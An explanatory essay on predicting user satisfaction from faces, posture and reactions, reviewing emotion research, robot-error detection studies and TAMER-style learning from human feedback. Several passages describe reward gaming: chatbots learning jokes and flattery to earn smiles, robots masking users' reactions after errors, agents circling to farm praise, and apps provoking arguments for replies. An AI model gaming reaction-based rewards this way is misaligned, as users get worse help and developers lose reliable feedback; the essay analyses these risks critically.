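In a typical experiment, researchers show people a film clip or photograph meant to evoke an emotion, ask them how they feel and code their facial expressions. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis that combined 131 results from 76 such studies, with 4,487 participants. The strength of the emotion correlated with the strength of the expected expression at 0.31 on average. People made the expected face in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, with a range from 11% to 35% across six emotions.

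The version published later, Durán and Fernández-Dols's *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), gives slightly different figures. The average rate was 13% for complete expressions coded with the Facial Action Coding System and 23% when partial expressions and other coding methods were included. The average correlation was 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions.

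Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They pointed out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. They also objected that the main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement and studies that compared the same person at different moments, which they argued would have strengthened the result.

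Both sides can be right because they apply different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings and facial expressions are linked, but it means that differences in feeling account for only about 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation in expression. That is too little to tell how a particular user feels from their face.

Less is known about specificity, because most studies did not report how often people made the expected face without the emotion. This gap is more serious for software that has to infer the feeling from the smile. People who are not happy can deliberately produce the Duchenne smile, which combines units 6 and 12 and which many researchers regarded as a mark of genuine happiness. The smile is also often absent in happy people. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 out of 55 and 25 out of 119 produced it. Interaction with an audience predicted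 the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

Actors make faces for a living, so they might seem likely to use the standard ones. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, analysed 604 photographs of 155 actors playing detailed scenes, such as a biker who comes out of a bar as a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. One group of participants rated the emotions in the written scenes without seeing the faces, and trained coders marked the action units. The researchers then scored how well each face matched the expected one:

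match = 2 × (units in both faces) / (units in the first face + units in the second).

If the expected happy face is units 6 and 12, and an actor shows both along with parted lips and a dropped jaw, the match is 2 × 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.67. The median match was 0.50 for happiness and 0.44 for fear and surprise, but below 0.4 for most emotions. Actors scowled in about 30% of angry scenes, and about half of all their scowls came in scenes that evoked other emotions. Poses that matched the expected happy face came from scenes that evoked other emotions at least as often as scowls did. For each of the nine expected faces that the researchers could check, at least 48% of the matching poses came from such scenes.

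These were still photographs of North American actors, so they show nothing about timing and little about other cultures. Some of the mismatches wouldn't matter to a developer. One group of similar faces, with raised cheeks and lip corners, came from scenes of happiness, interest, pride and surprise, and a museum might welcome any of these in its visitors. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* reports that when people from different cultures label faces in their own words, they agree robustly only on how pleasant and how intense the emotion is. The study also suggests that sensitive cameras could pick up patterns that people miss. For now, software has a better chance of telling pleasant reactions from unpleasant ones than of naming the exact emotion.

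People also rely heavily on the situation when they interpret a face. When participants in the actor study saw a photograph together with its scene, their ratings correlated more strongly with ratings of the scene alone (median 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (median 0.66). *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli, 2023) notes that a smile with a long gaze might mean affection on a date, but probably not on a used-car lot. A camera that records only the face misses much of what a human observer would use.

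### Averages and individuals

The strongest recent evidence that facial expressions follow regular patterns comes from very large collections of video. In 2021 Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used a neural network to label 16 facial expressions in six million online videos from 144 countries. Each expression tended to accompany particular kinds of events, and about 70% of this pattern held across 12 regions of the world. The network had learned its labels from human raters, and the researchers did not know what the people in the videos felt, so the result shows only that similar-looking faces occur at similar events.

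In a later experiment, described in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen and colleagues (2024) asked people in North America, Europe and Japan how they felt in response to 2,185 evocative videos. The viewers reported at least 21 distinct kinds of emotional experience. For each video, the average expression predicted the average experience very accurately, but individual expressions varied a great deal, partly because people felt differently about the same video.

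Averages work better because personal quirks cancel out. If 40 out of 100 viewers laugh at a clip, it is probably funny, even though most didn't laugh. A museum could in principle compare two robots this way, as long as similar visitors met both. It could not use this method to tell whether a particular visitor is satisfied.

### Smiles from frustrated people

People also smile when things go wrong. *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) compared acted frustration with real frustration. In the first experiment, which covered acted frustration, 15 employees of a large company described a frustrating experience to an on-screen cartoon figure that encouraged them to show their frustration. They did not smile in 90% of cases.

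In the second experiment, 27 other people thought they were testing a web form, which the researchers had designed to be infuriating.

1. The form rejected the date, for which it had given no format, and then an answer of fewer than 500 characters.
2. A large timer ran in the middle of the screen, next to a false claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished within two minutes.
3. The participants then had to solve nearly impossible picture puzzles, which the program marked wrong whatever they typed.
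4. Finally, the program asked them to look into the camera and explain why they had been slower than almost everyone else.

Participants in one study reported being very frustrated, yet they smiled during the frustrating experience in 90% of cases. They then watched a video of a laughing baby, which gave the researchers delighted smiles for comparison. Human judges did worse than chance at identifying the frustrated smiles, but a program that analysed how the smiles developed over time told the two kinds apart with 92% accuracy.

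The sample was small, and the program only had to separate two strongly contrasting situations, so it might do much worse on the mild reactions of ordinary users. The difference between acted and real expressions is a clearer reason for caution. The researchers found acted expressions much easier for a computer to classify, but a program trained on them would learn that frustrated people don't smile. It could score well when tested on other actors and then mistake the smiles of frustrated users for pleasure.

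Labels from observers can cause the same problem. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study of 110 airline passengers who had just reported lost luggage. Smiles that researchers classify as "felt" correlated strongly with how good-humoured the airline's agents and independent judges thought the passengers were, but only weakly with how the passengers rated themselves. If a company pays people to watch videos of its users and mark who looks satisfied, a satisfaction estimator trained on those marks may predict new marks very well. But the airport study suggests that it would be predicting what observers believe, which can differ from what users feel.

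### Satisfied people who frown

Even a perfect measure of happiness would not measure satisfaction with an answer. A museum visitor may laugh at a robot guide's joke but learn nothing about the painting. A programmer may lower their brows while working through a correct but complicated solution. Software that classifies lowered brows as anger would give that solution a bad score, even though the programmer is satisfied with it.

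Scherer and colleagues' theory helps explain why a frown is ambiguous. They propose that parts of an expression reflect separate judgements about an event. They predict that people lower their brows when they judge an event to be sudden, unpleasant or an obstacle to a goal, or when they judge that they have the power to deal with it. A user could frown at an answer because it is wrong, or because it is surprising and they are confident they can use it.

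Because of this ambiguity, a system trained on smiles and frowns will tend to get low scores for difficult explanations, corrections and bad news, even from users who are glad to have them, and high scores for jokes and compliments. Learning to favor whatever gets a smile is a form of sycophancy, even if the system says nothing false and the user never gives a rating.

### Differences between people and groups

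People differ in how they smile as well as in how much. Some lack certain facial muscles, and the muscles vary in relative size. Culture adds further differences. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies and concludes that spontaneous expressions are largely shared across cultures, while posed ones vary more.

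However, the review's table records a cultural difference in 8 of the 14 studies it lists as spontaneous. Most of these differences concerned how often or how strongly people made a face, which is what a smile counter measures. In one experiment, Japanese and American students watched stressful films. When a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students masked their feelings with smiles, while the Americans' expressions stayed the same. At the 2004 Olympic Games, athletes reacted alike at the moment of victory or defeat, but within a few seconds those from more collectivist cultures began to mask their feelings more. The result can therefore depend on when a camera takes its reading.

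These studies often treat nationality as culture, so we can't use them to predict how an individual will behave. They do show how a smile score could be unfair even if the software makes no errors. Suppose 80% of visitors in each of two groups are satisfied, and a camera detects every smile correctly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied visitors who smile | 45% | 15% |
| Dissatisfied visitors who smile | 35% | 5% |
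| All visitors who smile | 43% | 13% |

The robot appears to do more than three times as well with group A. Even if every visitor in group A were dissatisfied and every visitor in group B were satisfied, group A would still smile more (35% compared with 15%). A robot trained to get more smiles would therefore learn to favour group A. Comparing each visitor's expression with their usual one would help, but a museum robot rarely sees a visitor for long enough to do so.

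Software can also add errors. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier even after Rhue accounted for how much the players smiled. Le Mau and colleagues planned to code their actors' expressions by computer, but dropped the plan because their trained coders found that the software consistently got certain action units wrong. Neither result gives the error rate of a current product, which a developer would have to measure separately for each group of users.

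### How much one smile changes the odds

Developers want to know how likely a user who smiles is to be satisfied, and they can calculate this from these rates using Bayes' rule. Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's users are satisfied, and that 35% of satisfied users and 25% of dissatisfied users smile. Among 1,000 users, this gives the following numbers.

| | Smile | No smile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
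| Satisfied | 280 | 520 | 800 |
| Dissatisfied | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

Of the 330 users who smile, 280 are satisfied, or about 85%, compared with 80% of all users. Of the 670 who don't smile, 520 are satisfied, or about 78%. "Satisfied" is therefore the best guess whether or not a user smiles. A program that classified smiling users as satisfied and all others as dissatisfied would be right for 430 of the 1,000 users, while one that always guessed "satisfied" would be right for 800.

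How strongly a smile indicates satisfaction depends on the ratio between the two smiling rates, here 35/25, or 1.4. The odds of satisfaction start at 4 to 1, and a smile multiplies them by 1.4 to give 5.6 to 1. Reducing the number of smiles from dissatisfied users would help most. If only 7% of them smiled, a smile would raise the chance of satisfaction to about 95%. If 90% of them smiled, like the people filling in the infuriating form, a smile would lower the chance to about 61%.

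Repeated smiles from one person are not independent evidence, because somebody who smiles out of politeness or habit will probably do so every time. Five independent smiles would multiply the odds by 1.4 five times and raise the chance to almost 96%, but five smiles from the same person raise it less.

The average smile rate also changes little when satisfaction changes. If a second version of the chatbot satisfied only 60% of its users, then at the same rates 31% of its users would smile, compared with 33% for the first version. By the usual rule of thumb, a developer would have to film about 8,700 users of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Asking about 84 users of each version whether they were satisfied would be enough, if they answered honestly.

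If developers use smiles as a target, better answers can raise the first version's score from 33% to at most 35%, because only 35% of users would smile even if all of them were satisfied. A joke that makes one in ten of the unsmiling users smile would raise the score to about 40% without satisfying anyone's request, so under optimisation pressure the chatbot would learn to tell jokes long before it learned to give better answers.

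## Tests of predicting satisfaction from face, posture and distance

A single smile is weak evidence of satisfaction, but software can combine thousands of measurements of a person's face, posture and position over a whole conversation. The strongest result is from the museum study in Bonn, where the best model sorted visitors into satisfied and dissatisfied with 97.8% accuracy. Other teams tested their models on people who were not in the training data, and those models did much worse.

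### The Bonn museum study

In the summer of 2024, a talking robot head called Mira answered visitors' questions at the Deutsches Museum Bonn for just over three weeks. Conversations lasted a little over two minutes on average, and a researcher then invited visitors to fill in a questionnaire. Schiffmann and colleagues used the results to build a prediction test in six steps.

1. They kept 46 conversations in which the visitor was mostly alone with the robot and had completed the questionnaire.
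2. They averaged each visitor's answers to five items, on a scale from 1 to 5. They labelled the 15 visitors with the lowest scores as having low satisfaction and the other 31 as having medium to high satisfaction.
3. Software tracked each visitor on video and produced 23 time series, which are measurements repeated throughout the conversation. Sixteen described the body, including the direction of the head and the distance from the robot. Seven described the facial expression, with labels such as happiness and fear.
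4. A program called tsfresh calculated 783 features of each series, such as how strongly it fluctuated at a certain rhythm. That gave 23 × 783 = 18,009 features per visitor.
5. The researchers kept the ten features that best separated the two groups.
6. They trained four kinds of model on those ten features and tested each by leave-one-out cross-validation. A model learns from 45 visitors and predicts the label of the remaining one, and the researchers repeat this for all 46.

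They also tried two smaller sets of features, one from a program called catch22 and one they designed by hand to mimic what a human observer might note, such as how long a visitor looked away.

| Source of the features | Features to choose from | Best accuracy | Visitors classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| tsfresh | 18,009 | 97.8% | 45 of 46 |
| catch22 | 506 | 91.3% | 42 of 46 |
| Designed by hand | 766 | 82.6% | 38 of 46 |
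| None (always guess "medium to high") | 0 | 67.4% | 31 of 46 |

Always guessing the larger group would be right 67.4% of the time, which is the baseline for judging the models. The best model made one mistake. Its precision and recall imply that it correctly classified all 15 dissatisfied visitors and misclassified one satisfied visitor. The weakest model, which used the hand-designed features, classified only one more visitor correctly than the baseline.

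Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 67.4% and 97.8% in predictions for 46 people, but a flaw in how the researchers chose the ten features could.

### How choosing features can inflate accuracy

Leave-one-out testing is fair only if the visitor left out had no influence on the model, including on the choice of features. If researchers pick the ten best features using all 46 visitors before leaving any out, each visitor's rating has already affected that choice.

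To see how much this can matter, suppose that all 18,009 features are random noise, unrelated to satisfaction and to one another.

1. Among 46 people, a noise feature will usually have a correlation between −0.3 and 0.3 with the satisfaction label.
2. With 18,009 features to choose from, the ten strongest will have correlations of about 0.5, in one direction or the other.
3. A correlation of 0.5 means that the averages of the two groups differ by about 1.2 standard deviations. Ten unrelated features together put the groups 1.2 × √10, or about 3.8, standard deviations apart.
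4. A dividing line halfway between the groups then classifies about 97% of these visitors correctly.

Leaving out one visitor at a time would lower this figure only somewhat, because the ten features would stay the same. On new visitors, the model would do no better than guessing. The real features overlap a lot, since hundreds of them describe the same series, so any inflation in Bonn was probably smaller than this calculation suggests. But the inflation can be large in practice. Ambroise and McLachlan described the problem in data on gene activity, and *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recreates it. Accuracy was 93.3% when features were chosen using all the data and 51.7% when they were chosen anew in each round of testing, using only the training data.

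Schiffmann and colleagues do not say which procedure they followed. Their paper includes no code and puts the full feature tables in an online appendix. It gives a single list of selected features for each method, which suggests that they chose the features once, using everyone's data. Separate choices would have produced 46 lists, which might differ. But the published list could instead come from a final model trained after the test. The researchers acknowledge that the tsfresh results may reflect some overfitting.

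The reported significance levels also leave open whether the best features reflect more than chance. At least six of the ten tsfresh features reached p < 0.001, but about 18 out of 18,009 noise features would do so by chance, and the paper doesn't mention correcting for the number of features tested. But three of the ten best hand-designed features missed even p < 0.05, a level that about 38 of 766 noise features should reach. The reported levels may therefore include a correction or come from a different test than the one used to rank the features.

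The researchers also searched for the best settings for each model, but didn't explain whether they judged the settings on the same visitors they used for the final score. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that, across 2,047 datasets, picking the best of ten settings by their test results raised AUC by 0.04 on average, compared with picking a setting at random. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Part of the gain may be real, since some settings are better than others. The rest is an example of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, because the winning model's score is partly due to luck.

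Choosing features separately in each round would remove the unfair advantage, but 46 people would still be too few. *Feature Selection from High-Dimensional Data with Very Low Sample Size* (2020) warns that cross-validation helps only marginally when there are very few cases and very many features. The paper's experiment used just ten cases per class, which its conclusion calls unrealistic. In that experiment, two simple models did best when they kept all the features.

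The Bonn team could easily check its result by shuffling the ratings among the visitors and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of features. If the models still scored around 90% on shuffled ratings, the original score would be very little evidence that they can predict satisfaction. A more convincing test would be to try the model, without changing it, on the museum's next hundred visitors.

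### Predicting a rating

Even if the 97.8% is accurate, it measures how well the model predicts a rating, and none of the five items behind that rating covered whether the robot's answers were right. Visitors' responses to the items were fairly consistent with one another (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is the maximum), but this does not show that visitors learned anything.

A visitor's label also depends on other visitors' scores. The average score was 3.4 with a standard deviation of 0.81, which would put the boundary of the lowest third near 3, the middle of the scale. So many of the "dissatisfied" visitors may have been lukewarm. If the museum improved the robot until everyone gave it at least 4, the same rule would still label a third of them "dissatisfied".

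The best features would be hard to turn into advice for a designer. They all came from Fourier transforms, which split a series into rhythms, and included changes in distance, head direction and expressions that the software labelled as fear or surprise. None of the listed features came from the happiness series. The rhythms may also partly reflect how long people talked. A standard Fourier coefficient corresponds to a number of cycles per recording, so the same coefficient describes a much slower movement in a five-minute conversation than in a 35-second one. The paper doesn't mention cutting the recordings to a common length.

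That would matter if the museum used the predictions as a target. A robot might raise the predicted satisfaction by changing how long people stayed or how much they moved, and the designers would have no reason to expect either change to help anyone.

### Detecting failures on the faces of new people

Each Bonn visitor appeared only once, so testing on one left-out visitor at a time at least kept the same person from appearing in both training and testing. When people contribute many recordings, researchers have to put all of a person's recordings in either training or testing. Otherwise a model can learn that a certain person tends to be dissatisfied and recognise that person's face in the test.

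ERR@HRI is a series of research competitions on detecting robot errors from human behaviour. The third edition, described in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), used two sets of webcam recordings and tested only on people who were not in the training data.

In the first task, 45 people watched 46 short videos. Forty showed a robot or a person failing at something, and six showed no failure. A model had to tell from a viewer's face which kind of video was playing. The organisers trained a baseline model on 36 people and tested it on the other nine. The results below are inferred from the published scores.

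| | Model answered "failure" | Model answered "no failure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer was watching a failure | 259 | 24 | 283 |
| Viewer was watching no failure | 39 | 4 | 43 |

The model was right for 263 of the 326 recordings (81%), but always answering "failure" would have been right for 87%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the model's accuracy on the two kinds of recording. The model was right for 91.5% of the failures and 9.3% of the other recordings, so its balanced accuracy is 0.504, compared with 0.5 for a model that always gives the same answer.

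Other measures, like detection speed, can make such a model look better. On average, the baseline first detected a failure after 8.8% of the recording, but a program that reported a failure every time would be even faster.

In the second task, 29 people watched videos that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well or badly. The model had to infer each prediction from about two seconds of the viewer's face. Its AUC was 0.564 on six people who were not in its training data. This means it would give a randomly chosen viewer who expected a bad outcome a higher score for "badly" than one who expected a good outcome 56.4% of the time. With only 180 test recordings, a rough 95% range is 0.48 to 0.65, which includes 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing.

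Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the organisers' baseline in at least one task. The organisers' paper names no winners and doesn't report the teams' scores. Without the scores, readers can't tell whether the models are useful, because a model could beat a baseline balanced accuracy of 0.504 and still be too inaccurate to use.

These tests are probably harder than the Bonn study's, because people watching videos alone at home have little reason to show a reaction, and the "failure" label applies even if a viewer's face never moved. The results make it risky to assume that a model like the Bonn study's would work elsewhere, though they do not refute that study.

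### Errors in real conversations

*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous edition of the competition, which came closer to ordinary use. Its data were almost 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant, both using large language models. Two people marked 414 system errors, such as interrupting the user or failing to respond, and 224 moments when a user tried to interrupt and correct the machine. Users did not react to every system error.

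The organisers supplied 581 features covering the face, head, voice and words. They tested their baseline model on 20 sessions with five people who were not in its training data. It detected 39.5% of the system errors, with 163 false alarms, and 29.0% of the users' corrections, with 97 false alarms. These detection rates and the published F1 scores give the counts below.

| | System errors | Users' corrections |
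|---|---|---|
| Detected | 34 of 86 | 9 of 31 |
| False alarms | 163 | 97 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 17% | 8% |

Even these figures are slightly optimistic, because the organisers adjusted the alarm threshold after seeing how the model did on the test data. Competing teams could also submit up to three times, and two of them beat the baseline.

For short stretches of conversation, the baseline's accuracy was 83% for system errors and 97% for corrections. But only about 11% of stretches in the data contained a system error, and about 3% contained a correction. If the test data had the same mix, a program that never flagged either would have scored about 89% and 97%.

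### Estimating ratings for unseen people

In *User Experience Estimation in Human-Robot Interaction via Multi-Instance Learning* (2025), Miyoshi, Okafuji and colleagues tested a task closer to the one in Bonn. Each of 22 participants had ten short conversations with robots and answered 15 questions after each one, on a scale from 1 to 7. A model used faces and voices to predict the answers of participants it had not been trained on. It predicted the exact answer 35.1% of the time on average, and about 30% of the time for many of the questions on satisfaction and ease of conversation.

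The model did better than the 14.3% expected from picking one of seven answers at random, but it may have learned less about satisfaction than its score suggests. All the conversations designed to go badly used a robot that interrupted people and repeated their questions, while all those designed to go well used a different robot, which played music and danced. A model could therefore score well by recognising how people behave with each robot, even if it couldn't tell satisfied from dissatisfied users of the same robot.

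When the researchers merged the seven answers into negative, neutral and positive, accuracy rose to about 70%. They compare this with 33.3% for random guessing, but people rarely spread their answers evenly. If 60% of the answers were neutral, always guessing "neutral" would be 60% accurate.

Seven people who watched the videos gave the exact answer about 23% of the time, compared with about 33% for the model on the same participants. The observers had seen the answers of only two participants beforehand, while the model had learned from about 16, so part of its advantage may come from knowing which answers were common. But if attentive people often can't work out a rating from a recording, the recording may not contain enough information to predict it.

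*Why the face?* shows how much a result can change depending on which people a model is tested on. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) had participants watch videos with and without failures while wearing a neckband with two infrared cameras pointing up at the chin and cheeks. They used software to reconstruct facial movements from the images, and a model to try to detect when participants were reacting to a failure. The analysis covered 25 people.

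| Input to the model | Accuracy on unseen people | Accuracy after training on 5% of the same person's data |
|---|---|---|
| Facial movements from the neckband | 65.8% | 84.7% |
| Facial movements, gaze and head position from a webcam | 60.6% | 78.8% |
| Raw neckband images | 53.0% | Not tested |
| Raw webcam video | 51.5% | Not tested |

About 58% of the data came from videos without a failure, so always answering "neutral" would have beaten both models that used raw images. The researchers also chose their models by accuracy on the test data, which probably raised the scores in the middle column a little.

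People's faces differ enough for training on a robot's own user to help, but the last column may overstate the benefit because the researchers picked the 5% at random from the same viewing session. The neckband took 12 pictures a second, so many test pictures probably came within a second or two of a training picture. The model may have recognised moments from a video it had already learned about. To measure the benefit of personal training, researchers would need to test on different videos, ideally on another day.

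### Reactions that never appear or change their meaning

Larger datasets may improve these models, but they can't help when users show no reaction. For *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) introduced four kinds of failure into 240 conversations between people and a robot. After each turn, users reported whether they had noticed an error. Both the computer model and human raters identified only about half of the failures. Users often noticed an error but gave the robot no sign of it.

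Visible reactions also vary with the situation. Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) studied 41 people who searched for medical supplies with help from a robotic hospital cart, and published the recordings as *RFM-HRI*. People reported surprise and relief mainly when the search succeeded. A model trained elsewhere to treat surprise as a sign of trouble would get those cases wrong. After repeated failures, confusion became less common and frustration became more common, so a detector trained on people's first reactions might miss the later ones.

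### A robot that asks

Janssens and colleagues suggest that designers deliberately elicit feedback where they need it. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) describe a robot they built that does this by using people's reactions to decide when to ask.

In one example, a user who is building something from pipes asks for a blue one, and the robot picks up a green one. The system monitors the user's speech and facial action units and raises an alarm when a reaction suggests an error. The robot then asks, "Is everything going according to plan?" It apologises and starts to correct the mistake only if the user says that the colour is wrong, so a facial or vocal reaction alone does not count as an error.

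An evaluation with 28 people compared this robot with one that waited for users to report problems. The robot that asked detected errors sooner, but such a robot will sometimes ask when nothing is wrong.

In ERR@HRI 2.0, the detector of system errors raised 34 correct alarms and 163 false alarms, and missed 52 errors. If a robot used it and asked users about each alarm, correct answers would let the robot dismiss the false alarms, but it would still miss 52 of the 86 errors.

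| | Alarm lowers the robot's score | Alarm prompts a question |
|---|---|---|
| 34 correct alarms | The score correctly counts an error | The user confirms the error, and the robot can fix it |
| 163 false alarms | The score penalises acceptable behaviour | The user says that all is well and loses a few seconds |
| 52 missed errors | The score counts them as successes | The error stands unless the user speaks up |

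If the detector's output were used as a score, more than four out of five penalties would be wrong, and training would act on all of them. If it instead prompted the robot to ask the user a question, a false alarm would do little harm because the answer would correct it. But the robot would ask about ten questions per session, and sessions in that dataset averaged nine and a half minutes, so it would interrupt people roughly once a minute. A practical system would need a better detector, or a higher threshold that would miss more errors.

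Using an alarm only to prompt a question also removes the robot's incentive to hide its users' reactions. A robot scored on alarms can improve its score by making fewer mistakes, but also by making reactions harder to detect, for example by telling a joke just after an error. The incentive returns if developers reward the robot for having few alarms, perhaps because they want fewer interruptions. Rewarding it for reassuring answers brings back the problems of explicit feedback, since the robot could learn to ask when people are likely to say yes.

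A robot that asks users about errors only after an alarm also gets no reports of the errors its detector misses. Developers can estimate how many there are by having the robot ask at a few random moments as well. If users report an error in 5% of those checks, for instance, but the detector almost never raises an alarm, it is missing many errors.

The method works best for errors that the user can recognize. Someone who asked for a blue pipe knows that a green one is wrong, but a museum visitor who hears a false date for a painting will probably say that everything is going according to plan, because they don't know the date is wrong.

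## Experiments that train systems on people's reactions

Some researchers have built systems that learn from people's reactions, as Hibbard proposed in 2001, but on a far smaller scale. Most of this work is from 2020 or earlier and uses simple games, so it is mainly of historical interest. It includes one clear case of Goodhart's law, but the feedback in that case came from key presses rather than faces.

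### Learning to predict approval

TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", lets people teach a software agent by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) presented it as a way for non-technical users to teach agents new tasks.

1. It assigns each key press to its recent actions. People need a moment to react, so the agent may assume that a press refers to something 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier. If it switched actions 0.25 seconds before the press, the first action gets 60% of the credit and the second gets 40%.
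2. It fits a model that predicts how much approval each action would earn in each situation.
3. It takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

The standard version selects its next action based only on the approval it expects for that action, without counting anything it might earn later. The designers reasoned that a trainer who approves of a move has already thought about its consequences.

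Trainers' feedback has quirks that a programmed score would not have. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, note that TAMER is designed for feedback on an action that stays the same however well the agent is doing, whereas people may praise an action less once the agent has mastered it. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, looked at 46 trainers from two earlier experiments and found that 45 gave more praise than punishment and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the 46 had Tetris agents that could not clear even ten lines a game. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reports that 17% of Tetris trainers praised terrible play, which seems to be eight out of all 46 trainers. Only 27 of them taught Tetris, so the share was probably closer to 30%.

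### An agent that walks in circles

This generosity causes problems when an agent plans ahead. Knox and Stone varied the discount factor, γ, the weight an agent gives to a reward one step later. An agent with γ = 0, as in standard TAMER, maximizes only its next reward, while one with γ = 1 weights all future rewards equally.

Suppose a robot is 19 steps from a goal where its task ends. The trainer gives it 1 point for every step along the right path. When the robot walks in a circle, the trainer still gives it 0.5 points a step on average, because part of the circle leads towards the goal.

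| Discount factor γ | Value of walking to the goal | Value of circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 17.4 | 50 |
| 1 | 19 | Unlimited |

Circling becomes the better choice once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.96, because reaching the goal ends the praise. This happens even though the trainer praised each step on the right path twice as much as each step of circling.

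Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem. They tested it with recorded feedback from 19 people who had taught a simulated car to climb out of a valley. They fitted a model to each person's feedback and let new agents maximise the approval it predicted. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet for every trainer, the agent collected more predicted approval, the proxy for success at the task, with γ = 1 than with γ = 0.

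The 19 trainers never saw these agents, so they could not correct the agents' behavior. In a second experiment, 42 people trained agents live in a small maze. Success still fell as γ rose, although most trainers of agents with γ ≥ 0.99 gave more punishment than praise. One trainer of an agent with γ = 0.9 reported that the reward key got little response and only the punishment key worked.

The researchers partly solved the problem by sending the agent back to the start after it reached the goal and letting it keep earning points. In the example above, repeating the right path forever is worth 100 points at γ = 0.99, compared with 50 for circling. Agents then performed well at every tested γ below 1. But the maze had only 30 positions, so the agent could revise its whole plan about 40 times per step. When agents mainly revised their plans for nearby positions, as many learning methods do in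 larger tasks, generous praise caused problems again.

### An agent that plays badly when ignored

An agent might also get more feedback by behaving badly. In *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012), 79 students taught agents to play Tetris. One group's agents always made the move with the highest predicted approval. Another group's agents made worse moves when their trainer gave feedback less often. A third group's agents misbehaved just as much, but in response to somebody else's feedback. The researchers programmed this misbehaviour, so the agents did not discover it as a way to get attention.

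Both groups of misbehaving agents learned to play worse, even though every agent used its best moves in the performance tests. Across all the students, misbehaviour did not significantly increase feedback. Among trainers whose agents had become good players, those whose agents reacted to the trainer's inattention gave more feedback than those with obedient agents. However, the two groups had only 10 and 16 trainers, and the difference was marginal (p < 0.1).

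The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that bad behaviour attracts attention and better evidence that it harms learning. An agent rewarded for the amount of feedback it received would still have a reason to try behaving badly. For example, a companion app scored on how often users write back might learn to start arguments.

In the same paper, Knox and colleagues told 27 students that an agent was learning from their key presses and 30 others that they were only critiquing a recording. The two groups gave similar amounts of feedback and their agents ended up about equally skilled, so key presses, at least, did not depend much on whether people thought the agent was learning from them.

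### Faces that count

For *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues invited visitors at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam to teach a TAMER agent to play Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros. The 561 participants, aged 6 to 72, trained their agents for up to 15 minutes while a camera filmed their faces, and 498 of them provided usable data.

The researchers told some visitors that their happy and sad expressions would train the agent along with their key presses. Only the key presses did, because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult in a museum. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard with the scores of friends or relatives training agents in the same room.

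Visitors who believed their faces counted moved their mouths more around each key press, which the researchers interpret as exaggeration. The leaderboard increased movement across almost the whole face. A neural network then used two seconds of video around each press to predict which key the visitor had pressed. The table shows its accuracy on people who were not in its training data. Guessing would be right about half the time.

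| | Not told that faces counted | Told that faces counted |
|---|---|---|
| No leaderboard | 66% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% | 78% |

People's faces became easier to read once they thought their expressions were being used, the opposite of what Goodhart's law would suggest, probably because the visitors wanted the agent to learn. People with other aims may behave differently. Cui and colleagues warn that someone who knows a system adapts to their reactions may change them to manipulate it. In their example, a hospital robot tries to move through busy corridors without disrupting people. Someone in a hurry could scowl at it until it learned to stay out of their way, whatever the other people in the corridor needed.

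Deliberate expressions are also closer to explicit feedback and take effort to give. To keep reactions natural, Cui and colleagues told their participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research. A company selling a commercial product would have to tell users more to get proper consent, and the Amsterdam result suggests that users' expressions would then change. An estimator trained on spontaneous expressions might misread the exaggerated ones.

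Li and colleagues also simulated what an agent could learn from faces alone by replacing each recorded key press with the network's guess and training new agents on the guesses. In three of the four groups, the new agents did only a little better than agents trained on random feedback. In the fourth, which had exaggerated faces and a leaderboard, they reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents trained on the actual key presses. Both scores are poor, since an agent that one of the researchers trained using the keys averaged 120 points on the easiest level.

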